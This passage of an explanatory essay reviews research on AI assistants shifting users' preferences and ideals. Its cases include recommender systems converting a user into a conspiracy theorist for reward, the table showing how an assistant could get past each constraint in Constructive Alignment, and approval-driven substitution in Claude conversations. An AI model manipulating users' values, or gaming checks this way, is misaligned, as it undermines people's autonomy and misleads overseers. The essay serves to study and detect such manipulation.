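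In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes the idea, so he gives the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further one +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Over any period longer than two steps, it therefore gets the highest total by converting him.

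Suppose instead that the system gives Ana difficult novels, which she hates at first and then comes to love. Most people would call this education, even though the scores could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be impossible to determine the right answer from the mathematics. Telling the two cases apart requires information beyond the scores, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true and whether Ana knew what she was agreeing to.

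Limiting the system to planning one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. It couldn't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it could still use clickbait, which gets clicks right away and loses trust later. Holding on to the person's recorded preferences can also backfire if they were recorded after the person had been influenced. A system that had Bob on file as a conspiracy theorist would try to make him one again if he stopped believing the theories. Similarly, once Ana's profile said "essayist", her assistant might treat a return to fiction as a lapse.

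#### Limits on how much a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how they may do so. A system would try to improve people's wellbeing, as far as it could estimate it, within five constraints. The last column of this table shows how an assistant could satisfy each constraint, taken alone, and still replace Ana's ideal.

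| Constraint | What it requires | How substitution could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Ana's wants, goals, identity and values mustn't conflict too much. | It talks her out of writing, so nothing conflicts with the videos. |
| Reflective endorsement | She must be content with what happened when she looks back at the end. | It changes her values before she looks back. |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences mustn't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone. | Its developer assumes that she would have given up writing anyway. |
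| Epistemic integrity | The factual errors behind her preferences mustn't grow. | It tells her only true things, but picks the discouraging ones. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what she wants, it must keep her options open. | It keeps so many open that she never commits to any of them. |

The constraints are much stronger together, because talking Ana out of writing would probably break the limit on influence. That limit compares her expected preferences if she uses the assistant with her expected preferences under a baseline, such as having little or no help. It caps both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

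Suppose that Ana's commitment to fiction would have stayed at 8 out of 10, but the assistant's remarks lower it by 0.1 a day. The assistant exceeds a cap of 0.5 on the gap on the sixth day, and a cap of 5 on the sum of the daily gaps on the tenth, when they total 5.5. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on the gap as a limit on speed, but their formula measures distance from the baseline, so a slow drift can exceed it too.

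The method depends on the figure of 8, which can't be observed because Ana does have the assistant. A company could compare people who have the assistant with similar people who don't, but this would show only the average effect. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the caps for others to choose, and say that each choice involves value judgements. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor one for someone with an addiction, who may need a large change.

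#### Partners who help and partners who sculpt

Caryl Rusbult and colleagues found that people in close relationships tend to move towards their ideal selves when their partners see and treat them as if they already had the qualities they want. The researchers called this the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's idea that he was releasing a figure already present in the stone. People who reported more of this affirmation also tended to have better relationships.

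Rusbult and colleagues distinguish this from a Pygmalion phenomenon, in which a partner promotes their own ideal for the other person. In Ovid's story, Pygmalion carves the woman he would like to have. A sister who asks Ana about her characters is affirming Ana's ideal, while her mother, who leaves law school brochures on the table, is promoting her own. Both may be warm and encouraging, so Ana can only tell them apart by knowing whose ideal each one supports.

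Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and couples influence each other in ways that a user and an assistant don't. But the method is useful because it measures two ideals instead of one. A tester could similarly ask an assistant to describe the best life for Ana from facts such as her age, job and habits, without showing it her stated ideal. If its later suggestions were closer to its own description than to her stated ideal, it would be behaving like Pygmalion.

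### How readily people follow AI advice

How dangerous this is depends on how much an assistant influences its users. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

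People weren't much more cautious when the stakes were high, and over 60% still followed the advice. Stakes were judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but the model had only questionnaire answers, and Luettgau and colleagues think an assistant with a long memory might have a larger effect.

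The advice brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing compared with chatting about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

In these figures, people say they acted on a model's advice, but nobody checked whether they did. The figures also don't show that the model replaced their ideals with its own, since someone who already wanted to exercise and followed advice to take a daily walk was pursuing their own goal. There is also some evidence that people don't accept advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This is only mildly reassuring, because a capable model can easily produce a good justification for both a daily walk and a Sunday essay.

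An assistant can also weaken a person's ideal without replacing it. The career coach that Nepal and colleagues audited came from a randomised trial in which one group reflected on their careers with the coach for four days and another answered nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the coach ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful, with standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.08. They were also more flexible about their careers and, a month later, were exploring a wider range of them, which may have been good for some.

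The coach's constant praise was not linked to any of the outcomes, but the people it pressed most to decide ended up the most doubtful. The survey asked for each decision once, while the coach asked again when someone hesitated. The amount of pressing was not assigned at random, so doubtful people may have hesitated more and been asked more often as a result. Still, an assistant that kept asking Ana whether she really wanted to write could weaken the goal it was trying to check.

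### Signs of substitution in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They warn that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs.

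A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these things to happen. For value judgements, that potential arises when the user hands moral questions over to the AI. At the moderate level, a user might regularly ask it whether they are a good person, and at the severe level they might say that they trust only its ethical guidance. Another Claude model rated the transcripts, and on a test set over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

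Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Ana's conversations about her mornings would probably count as relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of all conversations. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and no cases of distorted value judgements.

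The study could have found zero cases even if AI sometimes replaces people's values, because the researchers could detect a case only if the user noticed it, regretted it and told Claude. Someone who has fully adopted the assistant's ideal wouldn't regret it. The study also treated each conversation separately, so the gradual rewording of Ana's goal over six months would have looked like a series of harmless edits.

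The figures for potential may also overstate the problem. People can ask for moral guidance without losing their own values, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to somebody isn't bad in itself. If Ana knowingly asked the assistant to choose a hobby for her, that wouldn't be substitution, because she had agreed to it.

People seem to like these conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training on approval could therefore encourage an assistant to substitute its own ideal for the user's, as well as to give in, since some users are glad to be told what to want.

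### Checks, and what each would miss

The simplest safeguard, suggested earlier for goals that an AI helped to write, is to keep Ana's own words and mark what the assistant added. Any revision that removed one of her words could then require closer review. This would probably have caught the drift from fiction to essays, but it would miss any influence on Ana before she speaks. If the assistant spends a month praising essays and she then says she wants to write one, the record will list the idea as hers.

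Another check is to reverse the user's ideal and see whether the assistant supports it equally. Testers could make two copies of Ana's profile that differ only in the goal. In one, she wants to give up slow mornings so she can write. In the other, she wants to give up writing so she can have slow mornings. Testers could then compare how often the assistant reminds her, how hard it argues, and how many questions it asks before it accepts that she has changed her mind. If one Ana can drop her goal with a single sentence and the other has to answer four questions first, the assistant is favouring one way of life over the other.

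Equal treatment isn't always right, because an assistant shouldn't support a starvation diet as warmly as recovery from one. Deciding which ideals deserve equal support depends on the same values the test is meant to examine. The swap also can't detect a bias that affects both copies. An assistant that turned every ideal into weekly targets on a schedule would pass, even if neither Ana wanted to live by a schedule.

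Designers could also try to keep the assistant out of the parts of reflection that people should do themselves. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles for AI journaling apps. The user should start the reflection, and the app should adjust its help to the user's state, allow for several interpretations, explain how it reached its own, and support the user's growth over time in line with their values. The paper compares six popular apps with these principles, including Mindsera, which summarises a journal entry in figures such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". The writer may accept such a summary before thinking about what the entry means.

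Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used such apps. Sixteen wanted to always or mostly start their reflections themselves, and 13 disagreed that an entry would still reflect their own thoughts if an AI had rephrased it. Eleven were open to suggestions as long as they had the final say over what the app recorded. The sample is tiny, and the researchers present the survey as exploratory.

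Having the final say protects Ana against changes that she notices and dislikes, but much less against suggestions that she happily accepts. In the career trial, both groups got nearly the same questions but ended with slightly different levels of commitment. This suggests that an app could leave every interpretation to its user and still affect her by replying.

The most direct check is to compare Ana's present ideal with one she recorded before the assistant could influence it. Before setting up the assistant, she could write a page about who she wants to be, which the assistant would store but couldn't edit. Once a year, she would read the page next to her current profile. She could then see any drift that was too slow to notice from week to week, and nobody would have to guess what she would have been like without the assistant.

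It would miss whatever had shaped her earlier, such as the writing group or a year of talking to a different chatbot. It also can't show whether a difference is a loss. People's ideals ought to change in a year, and an assistant that treated the old page as binding would cause the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. If Ana reads about the fiction she once meant to write and no longer cares, she may have outgrown it, or the assistant may have led her away from it. She would do better to discuss this with someone who knew her then than with the assistant. Her writing group would be an obvious choice, although its members would probably want her to keep writing.
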